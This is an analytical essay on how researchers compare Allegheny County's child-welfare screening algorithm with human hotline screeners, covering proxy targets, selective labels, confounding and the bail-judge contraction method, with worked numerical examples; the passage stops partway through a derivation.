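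The workers' own claim rests on what they were hired and trained to do. They also speak to the people involved, so they can notice when a goal that looked sensible in planning goes wrong in a particular case. One screener had understood that the tool would catch families who slip through the cracks, but said it kept flagging families who were already "tripping on every single crack". This is a substantive criticism of the target, and someone who never took the calls might not have thought of it.

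Families bear the consequences of both kinds of mistake, and neither paper includes interviews with them. A screener described a mother with no agency history whose referral became an automatic screen-in once staff added the father, because he had children with other women who did have a history. That connection may in fact raise the chance of removal, as the model predicts. The mother could fairly object that the county should investigate her for what she has done, and that better predictions would not address this objection. But if the father is dangerous, her child might want the county to come anyway, so even members of the same family can have different goals.

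The remaining option is for the public to decide through the law. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) relays an argument by Gerchick and co-authors that the AFST developers' design decisions amount to policy choices outside democratic oversight. How much intrusion into family life a county should accept to prevent a given amount of harm is a political question, and on this view neither a developer nor a screener should settle it alone. This answer is the most principled but the least practical, because Pennsylvania's law leaves the decision on neglect referrals to county staff, and the dispute is about how they should use that discretion.

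Much of this disagreement eases once the purpose of a comparison is clear. The fair way to judge screeners' work is against the job as their employer and the law described it to them at the time. A county deciding whether to buy or keep a tool should judge it by what the public wants from a hotline, which may differ from both the workers' goal and the developers' target. If the county uses one set of figures for both purposes, it has to show that the two standards are the same.

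### Inferring the goal from consistent decisions

Workers' decisions may reveal part of the goal even though their explanations are unreliable. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea. Its measurement rule, the more elaborate one in Guerdan and colleagues' table, uses the experts' decision as the label wherever experts decide consistently.

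The method needs past cases with the recorded information $X$, the decision $D$, the outcome $Y$, and a note of which expert decided each case. The difficulty is that usually only one expert assesses a case, so nobody can look up whether others would have agreed. De-Arteaga and colleagues estimate it indirectly:

1. They train a model to predict the experts' decision from $X$, and find the cases where it is nearly certain what an expert would do.
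2. For each of those cases they estimate how much each expert's past decisions contribute to that certainty. They use influence functions, which approximate how far a prediction would move if a given training example counted for slightly more. If the certainty comes from one person, or if experts pull in opposite directions, the case does not count as consistent.
3. They put the consistent cases in a set $A$ and build a new label,

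$$\tilde{Y} = \begin{cases} D & \text{if the case is in } A, \\ Y & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and then train the final model to predict $\tilde{Y}$ from $X$.

Suppose five screeners handled 100 referrals with similar records, each about a toddler left unsupervised. They screened in 98, and courts later removed 12 of the children. A model trained to predict removal would give such referrals a risk of about 12%. If all five screeners contributed to the pattern, the new label is 1 for the 98 they screened in, and a model trained on it would rank such referrals near the top. If one screener had taken 90 of the calls, the pattern might be only that person's habit, so removal would remain the label.

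Using data from child maltreatment hotline screening, De-Arteaga and colleagues found high-risk cases that experts had recognised but that the deployed model's training labels did not fully capture. This suggests that the workers' disagreement with the target has a pattern. The researchers' method also caught a larger share of these cases, which is less surprising because the new model had learned partly from the experts' own decisions.

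The method cannot distinguish shared knowledge from shared error. If all five screeners close nearly every truancy call, the label becomes 0 for those teenagers, including any who stay away from school to hide bruises. If only some screeners hold a prejudice, it may show up as disagreement, which the method sets aside, but the model will learn a prejudice that they all hold as if it were true.

The method also measures consistency only among cases that look alike in the records. Two referrals may have identical files while one caller describes a frightened child and the other is plainly pursuing a grudge. Good screeners will treat them differently, but the algorithm counts this as inconsistency and falls back on removal, even though the workers had relevant information that was missing from the records.

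The tool's scores also influence workers' decisions once workers have seen them. Staff in Allegheny felt pressure to agree with high scores, so a model trained on their decisions would partly be learning from an earlier model. Decisions from before August 2016 avoid this problem, but they were made before the county gave its screeners a longer-term view of risk.

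## How workers are scored on the model's target

Researchers compared experts with formulas long before Allegheny County had a screening tool. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. For each of 3,000 parolees, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as the crime and the number of earlier offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also judged the parolees' prospects. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe this as the earliest such comparison they know of.

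### Clinical and statistical prediction

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed about twenty of these studies in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. By Grove and Meehl's count, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in every study.

In a typical study, Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' forecasts of students' grades with statistical forecasts. Pollock quotes the details in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The sample was 162 first-year students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk made the statistical forecasts by entering each student's aptitude test score and high school record into an equation. The counsellors had both of these, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview. Their forecasts were about as accurate as the equation's for women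 and less accurate for men.

Grove later led a meta-analysis of 136 studies, on subjects including medical diagnosis, job performance and parole violations. It counted a difference only if it was about as large as being right 60% rather than 50% of the time. The formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 64. The formula never had more information than the clinicians, and in most studies it had less. Clinicians' experience and years of training made little difference to how they compared with the formula.

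This is strong evidence that formulas forecast well. But Sarbin's counsellors knew they were forecasting grades, and Burgess's psychiatrists knew they were judging prospects on parole, so the formulas beat them at a task they had been given. Nobody asked Allegheny's screeners to forecast removals, so scoring them on removals requires inferring a forecast from a decision about something else.

Psychologists argued about the choice of outcome. Robert Holt, whom Grove and Meehl cite for the opposing view, had objected since 1958 that many studies made clinicians forecast outcomes they had not studied. His objection cannot explain every case in which clinicians predicted less accurately than a statistical method. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy, psychiatrists predicted which patients would recover, presumably the result they wanted from the treatment. Of the 139 patients who did not improve,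 a simple rating scale identified 85% and the psychiatrists 49%.

Grove and Meehl also answer the objection that clinicians want to change behaviour, not just predict it. They reply that nobody can sensibly choose a treatment without predicting that it will make a good outcome more likely. This is right, and it applies to screeners too, since an investigation is pointless unless it is likely to help. But a screener needs to predict how much an investigation would reduce the chance of harm, and a comparison based on removals only tests how well screeners predict removals. A screener could be good at one of these predictions and poor at the other.

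Their best argument concerns a broken leg. Suppose an equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday, but the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone would overrule the equation. Clinicians often say that they overrule formulas for reasons like this. Grove and Meehl point out that when a clinician and a formula agree, they are right equally often, so any difference between them must come from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were usually right in those cases, they would win overall. They do not win overall, so their overrulings tend to be wrong. (Grove and Meehl allow that a few good overrulings may be hidden among many that come from weighing the same facts inconsistently, and they knew of no study that had separated the two.)

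The argument works only if "right" means the same thing for the workers and the model. One Allegheny screener wanted to close a referral with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody. If a court later placed that child in foster care, overruling the score would count as an error by the removal standard, even if an investigation would have achieved nothing.

### Scoring the hotline's decisions

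Studies of how people and models make decisions together usually score both on the labels already in the data. Guerdan and colleagues object that this assumes the labels measure what the people are trying to achieve. Cheng and colleagues scored Allegheny's staff this way, though they warned about this problem. They published enough detail to show what the scoring involves.

They counted each child in each referral separately, from August 2016 to May 2018, and left out referrals where the staff had no choice. For the model, they imagined a policy of screening in every child with a score of 15 or more and closing the rest. A score of 15 was the lowest that the county labelled high risk, and it gave a screen-in rate close to the actual one. For the workers, they used the decisions the staff really made, with the score in front of them. (For much of this period a technical fault gave staff the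 wrong score on some referrals. The researchers used corrected scores for the model.)

A screen-in counted as correct if a court removed the child within two years or somebody referred the child again within two months. A screen-out counted as correct if neither happened. The two-month window comes from the county's official evaluation. It makes this target slightly different from Version 1's, whose re-referral model predicted re-referral within two years.

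In a blog post about the study, Logan Stapleton, one of its two lead authors, describes a screener handling a report about a one-year-old. The parents had allegedly used cocaine and left the child unsupervised in a filthy house. The model's score was high, and the screener decided to investigate. This scoring would count the decision as a mistake if the investigation got the father into treatment, the child stayed at home, and nobody called again within two months.

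Cheng and colleagues first reported that the model would have been right for 51.0% of children and the staff for 46.5%. For January 2015 to July 2016, before the staff had the tool, the figures were 55.2% for the model and 49.7% for the staff. The researchers concluded that the model was better at predicting the outcomes it was trained on, but did not conclude which was better at the task the staff were doing.

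In April 2022, shortly before the paper's publication, county employees told the researchers that some of their data contained errors and sent new files. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

| August 2016 to May 2018 | Model, original | Staff, original | Model, corrected | Staff, corrected |
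|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 51.0% | 46.5% | 48.4% | 50.4% |
| Black children screened in | 71.0% | 61.8% | 67.9% | 50.2% |
| White children screened in | 50.9% | 52.8% | 50.0% | 43.1% |
| Gap between Black and white children | 20 points | 9 points | 17.9 points | 7.1 points |

With the corrected data, the staff were two points more accurate. Stapleton and colleagues withdrew the earlier conclusion and now think the data cannot show clearly which side is more accurate, even on the model's targets. They give no corrected accuracy figures for the period before the tool, so the 55.2% and 49.7% may also be wrong.

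The published counts suggest that the ranking changed because the model had more false positives than the staff in the corrected data. In the original data, the model would have screened in about 62 of every 100 Black and white children, and the staff screened in about 58. In the corrected data, the figures are about 59 and 47. Most children had neither outcome, so screening in more of them usually lowers accuracy. The accuracy figures imply that the model correctly flagged about four more children per 100 than the staff did in the original data, and about five more in the corrected data. It had about as many false positives as the staff in the original data, but about seven more per 100 in the corrected data.

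Accuracy is as poor a measure here as it was for Version 2's flags. Both sides were right about half the time, as a coin toss for each child would be. Closing every call would have been right about 78.5% of the time, because the original paper's results for each score imply that about 21.5% of the children had one of the two outcomes. Both sides' accuracy is low because they screened in far more children than went on to have either outcome. The scores still carry information, since 35.5% of children with a score of 20 in the original data had one of the outcomes, compared with about 6% of those with a score of 2.

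The same problem affects a finding that seems to favour the staff. In the original data, their decisions were more accurate than the model's at every score from 15 to 20 and less accurate at every score from 1 to 9. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the staff's discretion improved accuracy for high-scoring children, but closing some of those children's referrals at random would also have improved it, because the model's policy screens in all of them and most had neither outcome. At low scores the policy closes every referral, and screening in some at random would have reduced accuracy.

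The staff and the model can also be compared by the gap in their screen-in rates between Black and white children. In the original data, the model was more accurate but had the larger gap. In the corrected data, the staff were more accurate and had the smaller gap. The result for the gap is much more secure than the result for accuracy, because it held after the correction and, in the original data, at every threshold the researchers used. They note that a threshold of 15 gave almost the largest gap of any from 10 to 20. The correction also changed the screen-in rates from before the tool was introduced, which are now 50.5% for Black children and 42.7% for white children, a gap of 7.8 points.

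Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that real differences in need could justify a larger gap, so a smaller one is not always fairer. The gap also doesn't measure whether anyone helped the children, and an agency that cared only about accuracy and the gap would do best to close every call.

### A worked example

The corrected data still have no column for danger, so the ranking on the screeners' own goal remains unknown. Invented numbers can show how it might differ from the ranking on the target. Suppose the goal is to find children who are in danger now, and the target is removal within two years. The model and the workers each screen in 200 of 1,000 referrals.

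| Referrals | Number | Model screens in | Workers screen in |
|---|---|---|---|
| In danger and later removed | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| In danger but not removed | 160 | 50 | 95 |
| Removed but not in danger | 60 | 40 | 15 |
| Neither | 740 | 80 | 55 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |

Courts remove 100 of these children. The model screens in 70 of them and the workers screen in 50. The model has 70 true positives and 770 true negatives, for an accuracy of 84%. The workers have 50 true positives and 750 true negatives, for an accuracy of 80%.

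The same decisions can also be scored on danger. Of the 200 children in danger, the model screens in 80 and the workers screen in 130. The model has 680 true negatives and the workers have 730, so the model's accuracy is 76% and the workers' is 86%. Changing the target moves the workers from four points behind the model to ten points ahead.

To see why, let $n$ be the number of referrals, $k$ the number a side screens in, $P$ the number that meet the chosen standard, and $TP$ the number of true positives. There are $k - TP$ false positives and $P - TP$ false negatives, and everything else is correct:

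$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{n - (k - TP) - (P - TP)}{n} = \frac{n - k - P + 2\,TP}{n}.$$

Both sides have the same $n$, $k$ and $P$, so these cancel when one accuracy is subtracted from the other:

$$\text{model's lead} = \frac{2\,(TP_{\text{model}} - TP_{\text{workers}})}{n}.$$

This is $2(70-50)/1000$, or 4 points, on the target and $2(80-130)/1000$, or $-10$ points, on the goal. The factor of 2 is there because, with the number of screen-ins fixed, finding one more true case also means one fewer false positive.

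Let $a$ be the number of referrals the model screens in minus the number the workers screen in, among children who are in danger and later removed. Let $b$ be the same difference for children in danger but not removed, and $c$ for children removed but not in danger. Here $a = -5$, $b = -45$ and $c = 25$. The model's lead is $2(a+c)/n$ on the target and $2(a+b)/n$ on the goal. It wins on the target and loses on the goal exactly when

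$$a + c > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad a + b < 0.$$

The children who meet both standards contribute the same amount, $a$, to each sum. The two leads differ by $2(c-b)/n$, which is 14 points here, entirely because of the children who meet only one standard. Compared with the workers, the model screens in 25 more of the children who were removed without being in danger and 45 fewer of those who were in danger but stayed at home.

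### When the ranking survives a poor proxy

Removal is a bad proxy for danger in this example. Of the 200 children in danger, 160 are not removed, and 60 of the 100 children who are removed were not in danger. But a bad proxy can still give the right ranking.

Among the children whom courts removed, 40% were in danger. Among the rest, about 18% were. Suppose that neither side could tell anything more about danger than removal itself reveals. Then about 40% of the removed children that each side screened in would be in danger, and about 18% of the others. The model would find about 51 children in danger and the workers about 47, so the model would still win on the goal, by 0.9 points. In general, if $\alpha$ is the share in danger among children who are removed and $\beta$ the share among those who are not, then

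$$\text{lead on the goal} = (\alpha - \beta) \times \text{lead on the target}.$$

As long as removed children are more likely to have been in danger than other children, the poor proxy shrinks the model's lead without reversing it. Critics of the Allegheny comparison therefore need to show that removal is a poor measure of danger and also give reason to believe that screeners are better than the model at recognising danger that does not lead to removal. In the worked example, the workers are better at this. Of the 150 children they screened in who were not removed, 95 (63%) were in danger, compared with 50 of the model's 130 (38%).

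The example assumes this ability, but nobody has measured it at the hotline. The fieldwork makes it plausible that screeners have it, because they ask callers about danger and the model does not have the answers. The pattern that De-Arteaga and co-authors found in experts' decisions also suggests this, though the pattern could come partly from a shared prejudice. Cheng and colleagues suggest working out what screeners are trying to predict, finding measures for it, and repeating the comparison on those measures.

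We can know that a large enough lead on the target would hold on the goal even if we don't know what the workers can see. A referral adds nothing to either side's lead when both sides make the same decision. When they disagree, exactly one is right, and switching from the target to the goal can change which one and so move the lead by two referrals. If $q$ is the share of referrals where the two sides disagree and the target also differs from the goal, the lead can change by at most $2q$. A four-point lead therefore can't be reversed if $q$ is below 2%, and a twenty-point lead can't be reversed if $q$ is below 10%. This holds even if the two sides screen in different numbers of referrals. In Allegheny, the difference in accuracy was 4.5 points at first and 2 points after the correction, which would leave very little room for the target to differ from the goal even if the data were perfect.

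### Thresholds and the cost of mistakes

Accuracy gives equal weight to closing the case of an endangered child and investigating a family unnecessarily, though most people would consider the first error worse. Suppose a missed case is $w$ times as bad as an unnecessary investigation. To minimise total harm, an agency should investigate whenever the chance of danger is above $1/(1+w)$. If $w$ is 9, the threshold is 10%, even though about nine in ten investigations near that threshold will find no danger.

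When both sides screen in the same number of referrals, $w$ does not affect the ranking. The side with more true positives has fewer false positives and fewer false negatives, so it ranks higher however the two errors are weighted. In the worked example, the model scores better on removal and the workers score better on danger at every value of $w$.

When one side screens in more referrals than the other, the result can depend on $w$, how bad a missed outcome is relative to an unnecessary screen-in. In the corrected Allegheny data, the model would have had about five more true positives and seven more false positives than the staff per 100 children. The staff therefore score higher on accuracy, but the model scores higher if $w$ is above about 1.4.

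Raising the model's threshold to 17 would bring its number of screen-ins close to the staff's. In the original data, about 13% of children had scores of 15 or 16, and about 18% of those children had one of the outcomes. If the corrected data are similar, a threshold of 17 would move the model from two points behind the staff to roughly six points ahead. The correction is therefore weaker evidence for the staff than it looks, since it mostly reflects the fact that the staff screened in fewer children than a threshold of 15 would have. These estimates do not account for the effect of the staff's decisions on the outcomes. On this evidence, the model probably predicts removal and re-referral better than the staff's decisions do, and the serious objection to the comparison is still that the staff were deciding something else.

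The same difficulty with thresholds arises in medicine. In *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment*, Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015) compared formal diagnostic rules with doctors' judgment. They conclude that the differences are probably due to different thresholds for a positive diagnosis, and that the better choice for a given condition depends on the benefits of correct diagnoses and the harms of false ones. A cautious doctor who sends more patients for tests will score higher than the rule on sensitivity and lower on specificity, but doesn't necessarily know less about the disease.

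### Treating decisions as forecasts

A risk model produces a score, while a screener decides yes or no. To compare them, researchers can either turn the score into a decision, as Cheng and colleagues did, or treat the decision as a forecast. Grove and Meehl describe a version of the second method in the meta-analysis. Where clinicians had answered "yes", "maybe" or "no", and "maybe" meant an intermediate level of certainty, the researchers coded the answers as 1, 2 and 3 and correlated them with the outcome. This is reasonable if the clinicians were estimating how likely the outcome was, but a decision to investigate is not such an estimate.

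Suppose a screener correctly judges that there is a 10% chance that a court will remove a child, and screens the referral in because missing a dangerous case would be terrible. If a researcher codes that decision as a forecast of 100%, the screener will appear to have badly misjudged the risk. Error is often measured as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the child is removed and 0 if not. For referrals like this one, the coded forecast has an average error of 0.90, ten times the 0.09 for the screener's real belief.

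Coding decisions as forecasts also discards the order in which the screener would have ranked the cases, which matters because most earlier studies of the AFST measured its accuracy by AUC, and AUC depends on that order. For example, a screener might rank six referrals perfectly, with the two that will end in removal at the top, and screen in the top four. The full ranking has an AUC of 100%. But when a researcher reduces it to four yeses and two noes, the two cases that will end in removal are tied with two cases that will not. Ties count as half, so the AUC falls to 75%. A model with the same ranking would keep its AUC of 100% because it reports a score for every case.

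Researchers could avoid both problems by asking screeners to estimate the percentage chance of removal, separately from their decision. They could then compare the screeners' forecasts with the model's forecasts of the same event, as Sarbin did with grades. Grove and Meehl's record of 64 wins to 8 suggests that the model would probably do well. But a screener who predicted removal less accurately than the model might still be better at recognising which children needed a visit.

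## When the worker's decision changes the outcome

A careful screener asked to forecast removal would want to know whether to assume that the county investigates the call or closes it. The chance of removal can be very different in the two cases, and studies that score screeners against a model usually mix them.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians give every referral two outcomes, one for each possible decision. Write $Y(1)$ for what happens if the county screens the referral in and $Y(0)$ for what happens if it screens the referral out, with 1 meaning removal within two years and 0 meaning no removal. These are the *potential outcomes*. With $T$ for the decision, as before, the outcome in the county's records is

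$$Y = T\,Y(1) + (1-T)\,Y(0).$$

A screened-in child's file therefore shows $Y(1)$, a screened-out child's file shows $Y(0)$, and nobody ever sees both for the same child. (The equation assumes that the decision about one family has no effect on another, which is only roughly true when investigators' time is limited.)

If $Y(0)=1$ and $Y(1)=0$, an investigation would keep the child out of foster care. If $Y(0)=0$ and $Y(1)=1$, a court would remove the child only because of the investigation, and the removal could be a rescue or a mistake. Version 2 of the AFST estimates only the chance that $Y(1)=1$, so a screener cannot use its score to identify which children belong to each group.

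### Intervention effects

An *intervention effect* is the change a decision makes to the outcome later used to judge that decision. Suppose screeners send 100 children for investigation, the families get help, and courts remove 20 of the children within two years. If the county had closed all 100 calls, things would have got worse at home, other people would have called, and courts would have removed 60 of the children in that time.

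Scoring the screeners from the records gives 20 correct decisions and 80 false alarms, although 60 of the children were at risk when the calls came in. If the 20 are among those 60, then 40 of the children recorded as false alarms stayed at home because of the help. The screeners were right about 60% of the children they sent for investigation, but their recorded score is 20%. Better services would lower the score further, and if the help had prevented every removal, the records would show 100 false alarms.

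A model trained on these records would predict a 20% risk for such families. A county that relied on this prediction might close the next call of this kind, even though the family's risk without help is 60%.

Intervention effects can also distort comparisons between groups. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical school where every pupil who sees a tutor passes the exam, but the sessions clash with girls' sports, so only boys attend. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will appear to raise more false alarms about boys, because some of the boys it flagged had tutoring and passed. Allegheny's screeners investigated a larger share of Black children than of white children, which could distort comparisons of false alarms by race in the same way.

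Investigations can also increase removals, because an investigator may find grounds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The decision to screen in then helps cause the removal that is later counted as evidence for it. Scoring from the records can therefore overstate screeners' performance as well as understate it.

### Selective labels

*Selective labels* are outcomes that a database contains only for cases that received one particular decision. To measure how well a model predicts removal after an investigation, researchers need $Y(1)$, but they have it only for referrals that the county screened in.

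Suppose a county receives 1,000 referrals, each for one child. The county screens in 500, and courts remove 100 of those children. Nobody knows how many of the other 500 children the courts would have removed after an investigation. The number could be anywhere from 0 to 500, so if the county had investigated every referral, the removal rate would have been between 10% ($100/1000$) and 60% ($600/1000$).

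The range is 50 points wide because the county screened out 50% of the referrals. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that a larger sample does not help, because some of the new outcomes will be missing too. A million referrals in the same proportions would give the same range.

A decision to screen out a call can count as correct even when the child is in danger. Cheng and colleagues counted a screen-out as correct when neither a removal nor a prompt re-referral followed. Suppose a relative is hurting a child whom few outsiders see, and the screener screens out the only call about the child. Without an investigation, no evidence reaches a court, so the child is not removed. Nobody calls again, and the researcher marks the decision correct. If the model had given this child a 19, that score would count as a false alarm for the same reason.

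Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that where the model and the staff disagreed, they wanted the outcome that would have followed the model's decision but had only the one that followed the staff's. They assume that a child is less likely to enter foster care, and more likely to be the subject of another call, after a screen-out than after a screen-in, so the errors could favour either the model or the staff.

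This can affect every case that determines the ranking, because the ranking depends entirely on cases where the model and the staff disagree, and in all of those nobody carried out the model's decision. The earlier estimate that the model probably predicts removal and re-referral better than the staff's decisions do is based on outcomes that those decisions may have changed.

The removal rates in Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's evaluation also depend on the screeners' decisions. The rate was 7.1% among high-scoring children whose cases screeners had closed without an investigation, and 4.1% among low-scoring children whom they had screened in for one. If investigations mostly lead to removals, the true gap between the two groups is wider than the measured one, and if they mostly prevent removals, it is narrower.

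### Confounding

*Confounding* occurs when something missing from the records influences both the decision and the outcome. Suppose 100 referrals have identical files. In 50 of them, the caller describes a child who flinches whenever an adult comes near. The screeners investigate those 50 and close the rest. Courts remove 15 of the 50 children, or 30%.

Nobody had described anything so alarming in the other 50 calls, so investigating them might have led to only 5 more removals. An analyst who has only the files would expect 15, and would conclude that the screeners had missed 15 children instead of 5. The screeners would look careless to the analyst because they had made good use of information that is not in the files.

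Guerdan and colleagues contrast this with tasks where the decision cannot change the answer, such as estimating the nutritional content of a meal. In those tasks, a person with information the model lacks has an advantage. At a hotline, that information also determines which outcomes are missing, so it biases the data researchers would use to measure the advantage.

### Predicting what happens without an investigation

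Coston and colleagues tried to predict $Y(0)$, which is close to the latent risk that the AFST's developers had originally wanted. They trained a model only on calls that screeners had closed. This works under three assumptions:

1. The recorded outcome is the one that followed the actual decision, and the decision about one family does not affect another.
2. Among calls with the same records, the decision is unrelated to $Y(0)$. This rules out confounding.
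3. Every kind of call had some chance of a screen-out.

If all three hold, the risk without an investigation equals a quantity that researchers can estimate:

$$P(Y(0)=1 \mid X) = P(Y=1 \mid X,\ T=0).$$

Testing the model on closed calls alone would be misleading, since screeners investigate some kinds of family much more often than others. Coston and colleagues use a *doubly robust* estimate. For the average outcome if the county closed every call, it is

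$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat{s}_0(X_i) + \frac{1-T_i}{1-\hat{\pi}(X_i)}\bigl(Y_i-\hat{s}_0(X_i)\bigr)\right],$$

where $\hat{s}_0$ is the predicted risk after a screen-out and $\hat{\pi}$ is the estimated chance of a screen-in.

Suppose there are 400 similar calls, the predicted risk is 30%, and screeners closed 100 of them. The prediction implies 120 bad outcomes if they had closed all 400. Of the 100 they did close, 40 ended badly, which is 10 more than predicted. Each closed call stands in for four calls, so the estimate adds 4 × 10 = 40 bad outcomes to the 120, giving 160 out of 400, or 40%. This corrects the error in the prediction. The estimate is right if either the predicted risk or the chance of a screen-in is right, hence the name.

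Coston and colleagues first tried the method on 100,000 simulated cases, for which they knew both potential outcomes. The bad outcome occurred in 40% of cases without treatment, 4% with it, and 17% of the recorded outcomes, which mixed treated and untreated cases. They compared their model with an ordinary one trained on all the recorded outcomes. The ordinary model scored better against those records, but theirs scored better against the true $Y(0)$ and under the doubly robust estimate.

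They found the same reversal in more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline, using re-referral within six months as the outcome. The ordinary model seemed better when compared with the records, but the doubly robust estimate favoured the model of $Y(0)$. They then checked whether the scores also predicted foster care. The ordinary model's AUC was 48%, slightly worse than chance, and the $Y(0)$ model's was 62%. If the county screened in half of all calls, the ordinary model would screen out nearly half of the children who later entered foster care, while the $Y(0)$ model would screen in 73% of them.

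This is strong evidence that ignoring the effect of past decisions can ruin a model, but weaker evidence that the new model measures $Y(0)$ correctly, because nobody can test the assumption of no confounding. Coston and colleagues think the assumption may be reasonable, since the records contain most of what screeners use, including their own ratings of risk and danger. Those ratings must capture some of what callers say, but the fieldwork at the hotline suggests that they miss a good deal.

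The foster care check also depends on human judgment. Coston and colleagues expected the children whom workers later placed in care to have the highest scores. They say this assumes that social workers are competent at assessing risk. The assumption is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with using models to show that workers assess risk badly.

The method also required a target other than removal, because Coston and colleagues regard removal as observable only after an investigation. Some screened-out children enter foster care, but only after somebody calls again and the county makes a new decision. Coston and colleagues therefore used re-referral, the label that the county later dropped. This let them deal with the effects of past decisions, but re-referral has problems of its own.

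### Lenient and strict judges

Judges in New York City decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. When a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) dealt with it by comparing lenient judges with strict ones.

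Their data covered 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict this failure from age, the current charge and the criminal record. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

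That does not prove that the judges predicted badly, since they might have known the risk and still thought jail too harsh. So the researchers used a procedure known as *contraction*:

1. They took the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges. The outcomes of all these defendants are on record.
2. They had the algorithm jail more of them, starting with the riskiest, until its release rate matched that of a stricter group of judges.
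3. They compared failures to appear under the algorithm with failures under the stricter judges.

The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next most lenient fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear. The algorithm could have achieved the same reduction by jailing 2.8 points more, or a 20.1% reduction by jailing 6.6 points more.

Contraction requires the two groups of judges to hear similar cases. This seems to hold, because which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day. Contraction also requires that lenient judges are not unusually good at spotting risks missing from the records. The researchers tested this by using outcomes from the lenient judges' cases to predict outcomes in the stricter judges' cases, and the predictions were accurate. The effect of jail on flight is also known, because a jailed defendant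 cannot flee.

Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the algorithm made every decision, including releasing people whom judges had jailed. They had to assume that those people would have had the same outcomes as similar defendants whom judges had released. If so, the algorithm could cut failures to appear by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by about 42% with no more failures to appear. They then tried a worst case, in which everyone whom the most lenient judges had jailed would have failed to appear. In that case, 58.3% of the first gain and 44.2% of the second remained, so confounding alone cannot explain the result.

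Bail judges, unlike hotline screeners, were scored on a target close to their own goal. New York law required them to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly for this reason. They warn that it would be "foolish" to conclude that predicting reoffending can improve sentencing, which must also serve aims such as retribution and deterrence.

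They still checked for omitted payoffs, such as public safety, that judges might care about. With the same number of people in jail, an algorithm trained only on failure to appear would also have reduced rearrests by 11.1%, and rearrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. Black and Hispanic defendants would have made up 90.1% of those in jail, compared with 88.9% under the judges, but the researchers could remove this increase while keeping almost all of the other gains.

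Another of their checks is less convincing. In a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, judges who received guidelines based on predicted risk changed their decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues infer that these judges had not already been making the best decisions by their own standards. But people also follow guidelines because they feel they have to. At least one Allegheny screener followed a high score for that reason.

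The bail study raises a serious doubt about workers' extra information. The researchers trained another algorithm to predict what the judges would decide, and it made better decisions than the judges did. It achieved the same 9.9% reduction by raising the jailing rate 4.7 percentage points, while the judges had raised it 6.6. Whatever the judges noticed beyond the records seems to have made their decisions worse on average. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a later estimate by Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. A screener probably learns more from a caller's account of a child than a judge learns from a defendant's manner, but screeners may not use that information well.

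Researchers could try contraction at a hotline where senior workers screen in more referrals than junior ones. They would start with the screeners who investigate most often and have a model close more of their calls. This could show whether the model or the workers are better at ranking referrals by the chance of removal after an investigation. It could not show what happens to the children whose calls the model closes, because closing a call does not prevent harm the way jail prevents flight.

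### Bounds and breakdown points

Other researchers leave the missing outcomes missing and report a range. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, provide a general way to narrow it. The analyst sets limits on how much cases with the same records could differ in risk depending on the decision they received. For removal after an investigation, the assumption is

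$$\ell(x) \le P(Y(1)=1 \mid T=0, X=x) - P(Y(1)=1 \mid T=1, X=x) \le u(x).$$

Setting both limits to zero assumes there is no confounding. In the example of 1,000 referrals, courts removed 20% of the children whom the county investigated. Suppose the analyst is confident that the rate for the other 500 would have been no higher than that and at most 15 percentage points lower. Investigating them would have led to between 25 and 100 removals, so the overall rate is between 12.5% and 20%, a much narrower range than the 10% to 60% without limits. The analyst can base the limits on a related outcome recorded for everyone, or on differences between lenient and strict decision-makers.

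The same approach can test how fragile a model's lead is. Suppose a model and a group of workers each screen in 500 of 1,000 referrals and disagree about 200. The workers investigated 100 that the model would have closed, and courts removed 15 of those children. The workers closed the other 100, and $r$ of those children would have been removed after an investigation. If removal after an investigation is the standard, the model's lead in accuracy is

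$$\frac{2\,(r-15)}{1000}.$$

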